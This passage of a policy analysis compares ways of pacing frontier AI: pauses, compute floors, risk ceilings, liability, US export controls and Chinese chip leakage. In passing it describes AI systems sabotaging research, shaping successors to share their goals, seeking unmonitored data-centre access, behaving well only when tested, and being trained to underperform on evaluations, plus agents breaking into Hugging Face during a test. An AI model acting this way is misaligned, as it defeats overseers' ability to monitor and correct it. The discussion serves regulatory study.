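The simplest fixed limit is a pause, under which labs may use compute only to serve customers and must leave the rest idle. Labs would keep their revenue, and the government could impose the rule with almost no preparation. But labs might stockpile training data to use later, and their engineers could keep making inference cheaper. The AI Futures Project regards the pause as a stopgap.

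The rule would require labs to devote at least 70% of their compute to customers and at least 25% to safety research. A lab could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to outside non-profits. To stop labs from using the customer share to improve their own models, the rule would forbid them to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside. Auditors with the same access as trusted employees would check how labs used their chips.

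Under the publication rule, auditors would only have to check that the lab had published its code and results, not separate safety research from capability research. Suppose an experiment costs $10 million and leads to a discovery worth $30 million to the lab as long as its rivals lack it. The lab would make $20 million by keeping the discovery secret. If publication cut the discovery's value to the lab to $5 million, the lab would lose $5 million and have no commercial reason to use its safety compute on the experiment.

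Some code, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, would stay private, and researchers could ask auditors to approve other exceptions. The floor would start at about 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if labs spent all of it on capabilities. The government would then adjust the publication rules until the work produced useful safety results without too much capability progress, and only then raise the floor to 25%.

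But any capability discovery that still emerged would be published, so developers in countries without a cap could use it. Publication could also weaken limits on training compute, because a published method for training with fewer operations lets everyone do more below the limit. Publishing such a method could be an offence under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose. The AI Futures Project considers another approach, in which auditors confirm that the work is safety research and estimate how much it helps the lab's main models. That would keep more secrets, but auditors would have to make the judgment that publication was meant to avoid.

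The third option, an alternative to the floors, is the nine-month wait before a model may assist AI research. It would delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its own goals. The public would also probably get access to new models before labs used them internally for research. The rule is a small burden if progress is slow and has more effect if it is fast, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to object. Amodei has suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days, which is at most a third as long. With either wait, auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

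None of these rules lets one lab buy another's allowance, so all of them forgo the gains from trade.

### How fixed limits age

Supporters of these caps accept that a limit on operations becomes looser as algorithms improve. Miotti would have governments review the limit every year, Hausenloy and colleagues would lower it over time, and the open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* asks for a procedure for lowering it over time.

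Repeatedly lowering the limit gets harder over time. Based on past trends, Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run of about 4 × 10^21 operations would, in five years, produce a model as capable as one trained with 10^24 today. Sixteen H100s could complete it in three days. To hold capability constant, the ban would by then have to cover runs that their draft now leaves entirely unsupervised, and it would also cover far more harmless work. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

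They would restrict research as well as training because, they argue, a cap on compute alone would let capabilities keep rising through better algorithms. They call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", and hope to confine the damage mostly to AI research. An estimate of the cap's cost that counts only the compute it removes is therefore too low, because it omits the research that must stop to keep the cap effective.

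The need for agreement also favours a looser cap. Under the draft, the head of the technical body can lower the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both the United States and China approve it. If they disagree, the limit stays where it is while algorithms improve. A schedule of automatic reductions would lower the limit by default, although it could make the cap too strict if progress slowed.

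Another problem with share caps is that a lab's allowance grows with its total compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a newer proposal from the AI Futures Project, suggests limiting capability research to 15% of a lab's compute. In its example disclosure, a lab uses 64% of its compute for capability research. If that lab had to cut its share to 15%, its capability compute would return to the original amount once its total compute reached about 4.3 times its starting level.

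The AI Futures Project would counter this by measuring capabilities and tightening the shares when progress was too fast. Labs might then train their models to do badly on the tests, though the Project expects that auditors could detect this. It also admits that keeping the share constant would add most of the extra time at relatively low capability levels, when a slowdown is less useful. It would prefer a risk ceiling if competent assessors can make one work.

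Larsen and Dean defend the share cap as a temporary measure. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by a year, a delay they think is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to establish a more durable arrangement, such as the international agreement in *AI 2040* or MIRI's.

A longer pause creates its own danger if labs keep acquiring chips, because the labs could use all of them for capability research as soon as the agreement collapsed. *AI 2040* therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction" to deter countries from breaking the agreement. Scher and colleagues would let their council limit yearly chip production. They also considered destroying existing chips, which would give other states more time to respond to a violation, but decided the extra time was not clearly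 worth losing the use of today's AI.

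## The case for regulating safety directly

A lab can comply with a compute cap only by using less compute, but it can reduce the risk it creates in many other ways, such as testing a model for longer, monitoring it more closely in use, guarding its weights against theft, or withdrawing it when it misbehaves. A direct safety standard can count all of these towards compliance and let each lab choose the cheapest. It should therefore cost less than a cap for the same amount of safety, if the risk can be measured.

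### What a rule on risk saves

The two-lab example from the permit market shows how large the saving can be. The marginal value of compute is 100 − *q* for lab A and 60 − *q* for lab B, so without a rule A uses 100 units and B uses 60. Suppose each unit of compute creates 0.5 units of risk at A and 1.5 at B, because B has weaker safeguards. (A unit of risk could be a one-in-a-million chance of a serious accident.) Together the labs create 140 units of risk, and the government wants to cut that to 70.

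Under a plain tradable cap, both labs pay the same permit price and so give up the same number of units. Removing one unit from each lab lowers risk by 2, so each must give up 35. The loss is ½ × 35² per lab, or 1,225 in total. If the government instead charges 28 per unit of risk, the price of compute rises by 14 for A and 42 for B. A then gives up 14 units, B gives up 42, and the total loss falls to 980. The labs keep 104 units of compute instead of 90 at the same total risk, because more of the cut falls on the riskier lab.

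The saving is much larger if B can become safer. Suppose B can spend 200 on safeguards to lower its risk to 0.5 per unit of compute. Total risk would then be 80 before anyone gave up any compute. A charge of 20 per unit of risk would achieve the last 10 units of the reduction needed at a cost of 100, bringing the total cost, including safeguards, to 300.

| | A's compute | B's compute | Total risk | Total cost |
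|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | 60 | 140 | 0 |
| Tradable compute cap | 65 | 25 | 70 | 1,225 |
| Charge on risk | 86 | 18 | 70 | 980 |
| Charge on risk, with B's safeguards | 90 | 50 | 70 | 300 |
| Equal risk ceilings | 70 | 23.3 | 70 | 1,122 |
| Equal risk ceilings, with B's safeguards | 70 | 60 | 65 | 650 |

Under the charge, B would choose to spend 200 on the safeguards, because they help cut its charge per unit of compute from 42 to 10. Under the plain cap, B needs a permit for every unit however safe it is, so it would gain nothing from that spending. Even if the regulator responded to B's safeguards by issuing more permits, every lab would share the benefit, so in an industry with many labs each would gain little from its own spending. Christoph's risk-weighted permits avoid this problem because they in effect put a price on risk.

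Most proposed standards limit each lab's risk instead of putting a price on it, so they capture only part of the saving. In the last two rows of the table, each lab has a ceiling of 35 units of risk that it can't trade. These ceilings still cost less than the compute cap, and B still has a reason to buy the safeguards, but A can use only 70 units of compute instead of the 86 it would keep under a charge on risk. Once B has its safeguards, it creates only 30 units of risk and has no reason to go lower, while a charge would still reward further reductions.

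### A ceiling on the risk of catastrophe

The AI Futures Project thinks a risk ceiling is probably the ideal way to regulate frontier labs, although it would take longer to prepare than a pause or compute floors. The government would give outside assessors the same access to each company that its employees have. The assessors would estimate the chance that the company's operations lead to an existential catastrophe within a set period, and the government would average their estimates using the same weights for every company.

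Assessors have to anticipate risks, because nobody can learn from a catastrophe that ends human control over AI. They also have to consider everything the company does, including with models it uses only internally. The company would present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The AI Futures Project suggests that a convincing safety case might need to include plans for responding if a training run produces a more capable model than expected, and for catching a model as it tries to gain unmonitored access to the company's data centre. Assessors would also need reason to believe that the company would follow those plans under pressure.

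The example ceiling of 1% a month per company comes from a rough calculation. The AI Futures Project assumes that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top experts at almost all intellectual work. It puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover in that period at 75%, and thinks a good system of safety cases could lower it to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each create a 1% risk every month, their combined risk over 18 months is about 42%, close to the 40% estimate. The inputs are the group's own judgments and are meant as examples.

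A risk ceiling of 1% a month is very high by the standards of other industries. The Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The ceiling is almost 14,000 times higher per hour, and the harm would be far worse than a plane crash. The AI Futures Project doubts that companies could easily meet even this ceiling during a period of very rapid change.

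A monthly ceiling also limits only the rate of risk. If safety work stretched those 18 months to 30 and all three companies stayed at the ceiling throughout, the combined chance of catastrophe would rise to about 60%. To keep the total at 40%, a government would have to lower the monthly ceiling to less than 0.6% or cap each company's total risk over the whole period.

The main attraction of a ceiling over compute floors is timing, because a ceiling tightens as models become more dangerous. By then, the models would also be more useful for safety research, so each extra month would be worth more. A ceiling also lets a lab with strong evidence that its next model is safe proceed and use that model for safety research.

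A ceiling can also encourage choices that compute floors do not. Suppose a lab catches its model trying to give the next model its own goals. Slowing down would help a little, but the lab should stop using the model until it has a fix. It could keep the model running and still comply with compute floors, whereas a ceiling would give it a strong reason to withdraw the model, because assessors would raise their estimates. For the same reason, a lab might pay for AI monitors that watch its other AI systems, restrict what those systems can pass to one another, or give a named employee the power to shut a model down.

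However, a company that has to keep its monthly risk estimate below a limit will favour work that lowers next month's estimate. Research that might make much stronger models safe in three years does little to lower it. A compute floor for safety research at least reserves chips that could go to such work. The AI Futures Project also points out that short-term assessments can miss harm that spreads through competitors. For example, a lab might release a model that is safe as the lab uses it but helps a less careful rival train a dangerous one.

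The ceiling's other weaknesses arise because it depends on judgment. Companies would press for low estimates, and a hostile government could misuse high ones. The AI Futures Project worries that a badly run ceiling could displace rules that are harder to game.

### Approval instead of a charge for harm

A government could avoid estimating risk in advance by making developers pay for whatever harm they cause. In theory, a charge equal to the harm done to others, which economists call a Pigouvian tax, gives developers the right incentive, but that depends on what they expect to pay. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), an unrefereed preprint, studies the case where developers are more optimistic about their products than the rest of society and the regulator cannot observe their beliefs.

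Suppose a model is worth 50 to its developer. Society expects it to cause 80 in harm, but the developer expects only 20. If the developer must pay for actual harm, it expects to pay 20 and releases the model, even though society expects a net loss of 30. A charge of four times the actual harm would stop this release, but it would also stop another model worth 50 that everyone agrees will cause only 20 in harm. The regulator can't set the right charge without knowing what each developer believes.

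Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator use its own estimate instead. The regulator first either lets the developer release the model or requires a trial on a limited number of users. After a trial, it uses the results to decide whether to allow a full release or withdraw the model. Suppose the expected harm of 80 reflects an even chance of 160 or zero, and a small trial would reveal which at negligible cost. Releasing the model immediately has an expected value of −30, and banning it has a value of zero. Running the trial and releasing the model only if it proves harmless has an expected value of 25.

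In their model, this policy achieves the best outcome for society even if the regulator doesn't know what developers believe. They point out that Anthropic had already done something similar voluntarily in April 2026, when it gave a restricted group early access to its Claude Mythos model to learn about the risks. The result depends on the trial being informative and the release being reversible. They also treat society's beliefs about risk as correct. A test-then-approve rule therefore suits fraud or misinformation better than loss of control over a model, which could happen during a trial or before anyone outside the lab has seen the model.

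*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version of approval. The government would license several private bodies to certify labs that meet a heightened standard of care. Certified labs would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. A lab would join if this protection was worth more to it than the cost of meeting the standard. The private bodies could compete to find cheaper and better ways of checking compliance, but they may also compete for labs' business by being lenient. Ball includes safeguards against this, which would have to work well because certification would also remove some of the pressure that lawsuits put on careless labs.

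### The standards already in law

Existing laws are much less ambitious than a risk ceiling. The European Union's duties for providers of the largest general-purpose models have been in force since August 2025. In the United States, states have acted before the federal government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier labs to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, imposes similar duties and also requires independent audits of compliance.

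New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. These developers must publish a basic report when they release a new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also register with the state and publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks.

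One duty on these larger developers comes closer to what a risk ceiling would need. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that every three months they must send the state a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. A model can be dangerous well before release, especially if the lab uses it to do AI research. But the company writes the assessment itself, and the law sets no maximum level of risk.

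The penalties are also small. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in revenue, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue, and for the leading labs it is negligible. The state attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November 2026, which may make detection more likely. Even so, the laws probably rely more on publicity than on fines.

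The federal government has so far settled for a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026 (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, set up an internal team to check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for fixing problems. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the agreement does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Two companies could therefore pass their audits under quite different standards, and nobody could use the results to compare the companies' risks.

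All of these are procedural standards, so a company can follow every step and still build something dangerous, as long as it honestly describes what it is doing. Careless testing can even create risk. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. The stronger argument for the present laws is that they produce information. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that this may be the main purpose of frontier regulation for now, because governments need to know much more about the risks before they can sensibly decide how strict to be.

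Ball and Ramakrishnan would also change which companies the rules cover. Most laws use training compute to identify dangerous models, which brings back some of the problems of a cap. For example, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024 would almost certainly not have covered OpenAI's o1-mini, released the same month, because the model used too little training compute, even though it beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. They would prefer to cover any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research or compute each year, and then regulate its conduct as a whole. A standard could then address risks such as stolen research secrets and employees who sabotage safety systems, which have little to do with the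 size of any one model.

### What compliance costs

The most quoted estimates of what safety standards cost come from people who support them. *AI Safety and the US-China Arms Race* (2024), from the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for mandatory testing, puts the cost of evaluating a model before release at less than 0.5% of the upfront cost of training it. *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (Wilson, 2024), by an analyst at the same organisation, gives the calculation, pricing a high-quality set of evaluations at about $235,000. That is 0.12% of the estimated $191 million Google spent on training Gemini, and 0.3% of the $78 million for GPT-4.

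Wilson expected this share to shrink as training became more expensive, but testing has become more expensive too. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander allows $25 million for it, about a hundred times as much. He starts from his estimates of the annual budgets of two non-profit testing groups, METR ($5 million) and Apollo Research ($15 million), and adds an allowance for the higher salaries at large companies. He gives the likely cost of training GPT-6 as $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would be at most a thousandth of the total.

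These figures cover the staff and computing needed to run tests, but not the cost of delaying a finished model's release until the results are in. Suppose a new model would bring in $50 million a day more than the one it replaces. A two-week delay would cost its developer $700 million, 28 times Alexander's testing budget. People at AI labs told Alexander that most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a total of 1% of training costs. For a model that costs $25 billion to train, that is $250 million, which would cover at most four or five days of delay at $50 million a day. A lab can avoid much of the delay by testing during training, but this would be harder if a regulator insisted on checking the final version.

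Alexander thinks the next round of rules, including outside audits, might add another 1%. Even then, he calculates, a country with ten times its rival's compute could train a model about 9.8 times as large as its rival's best, instead of ten times. He also argues that rules on protecting model weights would offset some of the cost by making the weights harder for foreign spies to steal. The Center for AI Policy argues that testing would offset some of it too, by making businesses more willing to use AI. If that effect were large, labs would have a commercial reason to test without being told to, unless customers couldn't tell a thorough test from a superficial one.

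Standards also cost the government money. IFP, a think tank, estimates that even a minimal version of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models, would need $26 million a year. The centre had about $15 million in the 2026 fiscal year, less than Alexander's testing budget for a single company. Giving assessors employee-level access to every frontier lab would cost far more.

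More importantly, a standard can be cheap because it changes very little. All of these estimates cover only the cost of tests and audits, and assume that the lab then goes ahead. A binding ceiling on risk makes a lab postpone or abandon work it wanted to do, and the value of that work is the main cost. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an unrefereed simulation calibrated on the AI Futures Project's judgments, finds that one way of keeping to both a ceiling and a deadline would cost customers 13% of the value of five years of AI services. A government can therefore infer little about the cost of a strict standard from estimates of 0.5% or 1% of training costs.

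### When the risk estimate is wrong

Gan lists what a regulator would have to observe to enforce each of six pacing rules. For compute floors, the regulator must see how the lab classifies its compute and whether it publishes its safety research. For a risk ceiling, it must observe the risk itself, as judged by third parties. Nobody has yet shown that they can judge this risk for frontier AI. METR has published an assessment of risk at AI companies, using access the companies gave voluntarily, but it contains no numerical estimates, which a ceiling would require.

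Assessors would also start from very different views. Guerreiro and colleagues note that among Turing Award winners, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about the dangers of AI, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton think such fears are overblown. Suppose three equally weighted assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1%, 0.5% and 5%. The average is about 1.9%, so the company fails a 1% ceiling, although two of the three put the risk well below it. If the company persuades the most worried assessor to lower their estimate to 2%, the average falls to about 0.9% and it passes. If the regulator used the median instead, the company would pass at 0.5% however high the most worried assessor's estimate was.

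Test results would settle only some of these disagreements. A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave well only during the test, and a lab could deliberately train its models to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. The AI Futures Project thinks assessors could usually catch a lab doing this. They could train a copy of the model further on the tested tasks to see whether it has abilities the tests missed, and use AI auditors to search the lab's research for signs of such deliberate training. Hidden bad intentions would be harder to find this way than hidden abilities, because further training shows what a model can do, not what it would choose to do.

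A noisy estimate of risk could be a better target for regulation than an exact count of compute. *Sufficient Statistics for Imperfect Externality-Correcting Policies* (Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues, 2016) studies how much is lost when a policy does not match the harm exactly. In one of its cases, fuel-economy rules ignored how long different types of car last, and so achieved only a quarter to a third of the welfare gain possible under a better-targeted policy. In another, random errors in measuring the harm reduced welfare only slightly. The published version, *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies* (2020), shows that under certain conditions the relative gain from a policy depends on how closely the thing it charges for tracks the harm.

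The same holds for the two labs when B has no new safeguards and is actually three times as risky per unit as A. In this example, the regulator knows how much total risk must fall but relies on assessors to compare the labs. If they think B is five times as risky as A, the cost of reaching 70 rises from 980 to 995. If they think B is only one and a half times as risky, it rises to 1,053. Both costs are below the compute cap's 1,225. Charging by assessed risk costs less than the cap in this example however badly the assessors misjudge the gap, as long as they know which lab is riskier. If they instead think A is three times as risky as B, the cost rises to 2,722.

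An error in the overall level of risk is far more serious. Suppose pressure from the labs leads assessors to halve all their estimates. The labs' 140 units of risk are then recorded as 70, so a limit of 70 requires no change and real risk stays at 140. This is also the most likely error, because all the labs would push for lower estimates. A cap of 90 units of compute, set before the pressure began, would still have held risk to 70.

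But the government also needed a risk estimate to set the cap at 90, and that estimate goes out of date unless somebody revises it. If better algorithms made every unit of compute twice as dangerous, the same 90 units would create 140 units of risk, as much as the corrupted standard allowed. If risk tripled every year, the rate at which Scher and colleagues assume algorithms improve, it would double in less than eight months. Honest assessors would notice and tighten the standard. A standard can therefore respond more quickly when the risk really changes, although a cap is better protected against people who want to understate the risk.

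A government could combine direct safety regulation with a compute cap, as a backstop in case the assessors fail. In the example, the charge on risk led the labs to use 104 units, so a tradable cap at 104 would add no cost at first. If the assessors then halved their estimates, the cap would keep risk at 84 instead of letting it return to 140. The cap would become costly once B adopted its safeguards, because the labs could then safely use 140 units but would still be held to 104. The total cost would be 984 instead of 300, although risk would also fall, to 52. To recover the rest of the saving, the government would have to raise the cap on the assessors' advice that B was now safer, even though the cap was meant to protect against failures by those same assessors.

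## Whether caps move development to places they do not reach

A compute cap binds only the developers and kinds of work it covers. Critics expect everyone else to expand, so a country with a cap would lose valuable work and still face the danger. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, argued that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and so "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

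Economists call this effect leakage and measure it as the rise in unregulated activity divided by the fall in regulated activity. If a cap removes 100 units of compute and 40 reappear elsewhere, leakage is 40% and total compute falls by 60 units. Total risk rises only if each unit that reappears is more than 2.5 times as risky as each unit removed. This break-even ratio is 1 divided by the leakage rate, so it is 10 when leakage is 10% and 1.25 when leakage is 80%.

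The units of development that move outside the cap may well be riskier. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports Anthropic's argument that Chinese developers have released near-frontier models without guardrails against misuse. Anthropic competes with those developers, and nobody has reliably measured the difference in risk. Even when total risk falls, leakage makes a cap less worthwhile, because the country gives up the value of 100 units but gets the safety benefit of removing only 60.

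Only activity that the cap causes counts as leakage. A model that a Chinese lab would have trained anyway does not count, although the lab gains on an American lab that has slowed down. Leakage adds risk elsewhere, while a shrinking lead changes who has the strongest AI, and a cap could cause either without the other. Leakage can also be negative, because if foreign labs learn from American models, a slower American frontier will slow them too.

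### Doing more with less compute at home

A capped lab can try to make up for lost compute with better algorithms and data. If efficiency triples each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a lab that had lost half its compute would regain its old capability in under eight months. But without the cap, the lab would have had most of those algorithms anyway and twice the compute to run them on, so the only progress that offsets the cap is the extra progress the cap itself causes.

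Scarcity can also slow this kind of progress, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a group that tracks AI trends, says that most compute spending at AI labs goes to experiments. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that 3.5 times as much compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, which is roughly the square root of the increase in compute. If the same relation holds for cuts, halving a lab's compute would slow its research by about 30%, and efficiency that would have tripled in a year would grow about 2.2-fold instead.

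A cap on training compute alone leaves labs more room to substitute inference compute, because they increasingly use finished models to do research. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes a November 2026 report by METR on faster progress at Anthropic. METR was confident that the acceleration in late 2025 did not come from faster growth in training compute, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The models doing this research run on inference compute inside the lab, which a cap on total compute would cover but a training cap would not. METR's conclusions rest partly on Anthropic's own measure of capability and on data that outsiders cannot check.

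How the cap defines training matters just as much. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, infers that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and from the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI also estimates that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. If so, a limit just high enough to permit GPT-4.5 would also have permitted GPT-5, the more capable model.

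That pattern did not last, since OpenAI's pretraining has improved again from GPT-5.3 onwards. But the later stages of training have kept growing. According to the Hindustan Times article, American firms now spend more than half their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024.

A limit on the size of a training run also changes which runs labs choose. A lab that had planned a run 20% above the limit would lose little by trimming it, so many runs would probably end up just below the limit. Trimming complies with the limit and reduces compute, but the reduction disappears if the lab uses the saved compute for later training that the limit does not count, or to run the model for longer on each problem. A cap on a lab's total compute prevents both, but it also restricts harmless work.

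### Foreign labs and open weights

A cap that applied only to chips on American soil would give American labs a reason to build data centres elsewhere. Governments can avoid this by applying a rule according to where a company has its headquarters. The US chip controls of November 2026 already apply to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the data centre is in another foreign country. A cap could treat American labs the same way. A lab could then escape the cap only by moving its headquarters, and it would still need chips whose export the US government controls.

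Customers could also switch to foreign models. A cap on capability research gives them little immediate reason to, because labs can still serve existing models and may have more compute to do so. They would have more reason to switch as foreign models caught up. Lower prices could also attract them. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) reports that China's leading labs, with some exceptions, openly publish details of their models and charge far less than American labs for access. It argues that this openness speeds up both the global spread of Chinese AI and the labs' own improvements.

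Most of these labs also release model weights, so anyone can download a model and run it without the developer's permission, and an American cap cannot remove copies already downloaded. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire describes Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, as the best open-weight model. A joint US and British government assessment put it about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities. A dangerous ability that first appears in an American lab might therefore be free to download about six months later.

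But the download would also be available without a cap, and perhaps sooner. The White House says Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data it had illicitly obtained from American labs. If so, holding back the American models would also hold back Moonshot's open model. The supply of open models also depends on their makers' commercial choices. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba shows signs of favouring closed releases, and that Meta, once a prominent advocate of open models, has been backing away from them.

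### How Chinese labs coped with scarce chips

American controls on chip exports to China are the closest thing to a real-world test of a compute cap. They limited the compute available to a whole industry but left it free to look for substitutes.

Much of the demand that US export controls blocked in China moved to Southeast Asia. As the United States tightened its controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A US rule from October 2023 banned exports to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention renting computing time to such an entity. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion from January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity, roughly as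 much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that Chinese companies would use much of the new capacity.

By late 2026, rented chips abroad supplied nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates in Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Calculating a leakage rate from these shares requires a guess at how much compute China would have had without the controls. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. On a fixed budget, an industry that now has 100 units of compute would have had 160 without the controls. If 44 of the 100 units are rented or smuggled, other sources supply only 56, a fall of 104. Renting and smuggling replace 44 of those 104 units, so leakage is about 42%.

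This figure is very rough. It would be lower if Chinese companies would have spent more on cheaper chips, and higher if it included the Chinese-made chips that replaced American ones. But it suggests that a leaky rule can still remove a lot of compute.

Chinese labs also learned to use less compute. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a congressional committee, says efficiency is much more central to their research than to American labs' research, "largely out of necessity". One technique is quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it needs less memory and computation, but makes it perform somewhat worse. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model with about 4 × 10^24 operations, a tenth of its speculative figure for OpenAI's o1. But American labs can read about such methods and apply them to far more compute.

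Chinese labs gain a more one-sided advantage from distillation, in which a developer prompts one model and trains another on its answers. Companies often distill their own models (CNAS 2026), and some sell tools for it. American labs object when competitors distill their models in violation of their terms of service. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that Anthropic had traced more than 16 million such interactions, through more than 24,000 accounts, to three Chinese companies. By September, Anthropic reported tracing more than 180 million messages over five months to five companies.

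Distillation can substantially improve a small model. In one study that the Hindustan Times describes, a small DeepSeek model raised its score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model. Epoch AI tentatively concludes from several such cases that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broadly similar capabilities severalfold, but probably not tenfold. The savings are limited because performance falls as models shrink. On a difficult mathematics test, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with nearly as many active parameters scored 72.6%, and one with about a twenty-fifth as many as R1 scored 28.9%.

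An American cap would probably leak less than these figures suggest. Chinese labs made up for scarce chips partly by learning from stronger models, and a capped leader would have no stronger model to learn from. China's government had little reason to help enforce American controls, whereas domestic courts and auditors would help enforce an American cap.

### The November 2026 rule on rented compute

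The Commerce Department's new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip capacity, across one data centre or several linked ones. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, equates this with about 760 Nvidia H100s. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a cluster of that size could perform 10^24 operations in about two weeks. Chinese companies could therefore do research and train modest models within the limit, but could not train competitive frontier models.

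The rule applies to both new and existing services. Data centres that already exceed the limit must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, unless the buyer is based in the United States and the exporter reports the shipments.

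ChinaTalk estimates that rented compute is a fifth of China's total supply but a third of the compute it can use to train the most advanced models, because rented chips sit in larger clusters. In its model, every 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops sets China's frontier compute back a little more than a month by the end of 2028. If that relation held throughout, stopping half of the rented compute would set it back five or six months. The delay in capability would probably be shorter because Chinese labs can still copy.

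Early signs suggest that the rule matters. Tencent has told analysts that it will train its models more slowly, and Alibaba's chief executive expects that its shortage of compute could worsen over the next two years. Mint expects smaller labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot to suffer most, because they lack the large companies' chip stockpiles and other sources of income. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites reports that Zhipu has postponed releases and that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. It also suggests that China's lag could grow to nine months, but this forecast is much weaker evidence than the spare capacity.

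How long this lasts depends on enforcement. The rule exempts compute that companies use exclusively for commercial recommendation systems, and ByteDance, a major user of the region's data centres, runs one of the largest. ChinaTalk also doubts the Commerce Department's willingness to act. It notes that the rule does not yet cover chips that Chinese companies rent inside the United States, though ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify this. Eventually China may be able to replace the chips, but for now that is difficult. CXMT has started to make the kind of memory that South Korean suppliers first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*.

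### How much followers depend on the leader

Most estimates of the American lead in 2026 are close to half a year. Epoch AI finds an average lead of seven months on its capabilities index, with a range of four to 14. Dan Wang puts the lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and the AI Futures Project puts it at four to eight.

These numbers usually measure how long ago American labs had the capabilities Chinese labs have today. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes this from how long Chinese labs will need to reach today's American capabilities. The second measure is more useful for assessing a cap. On LessWrong, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, go further and ask what would happen to the gap if American labs slowed down.

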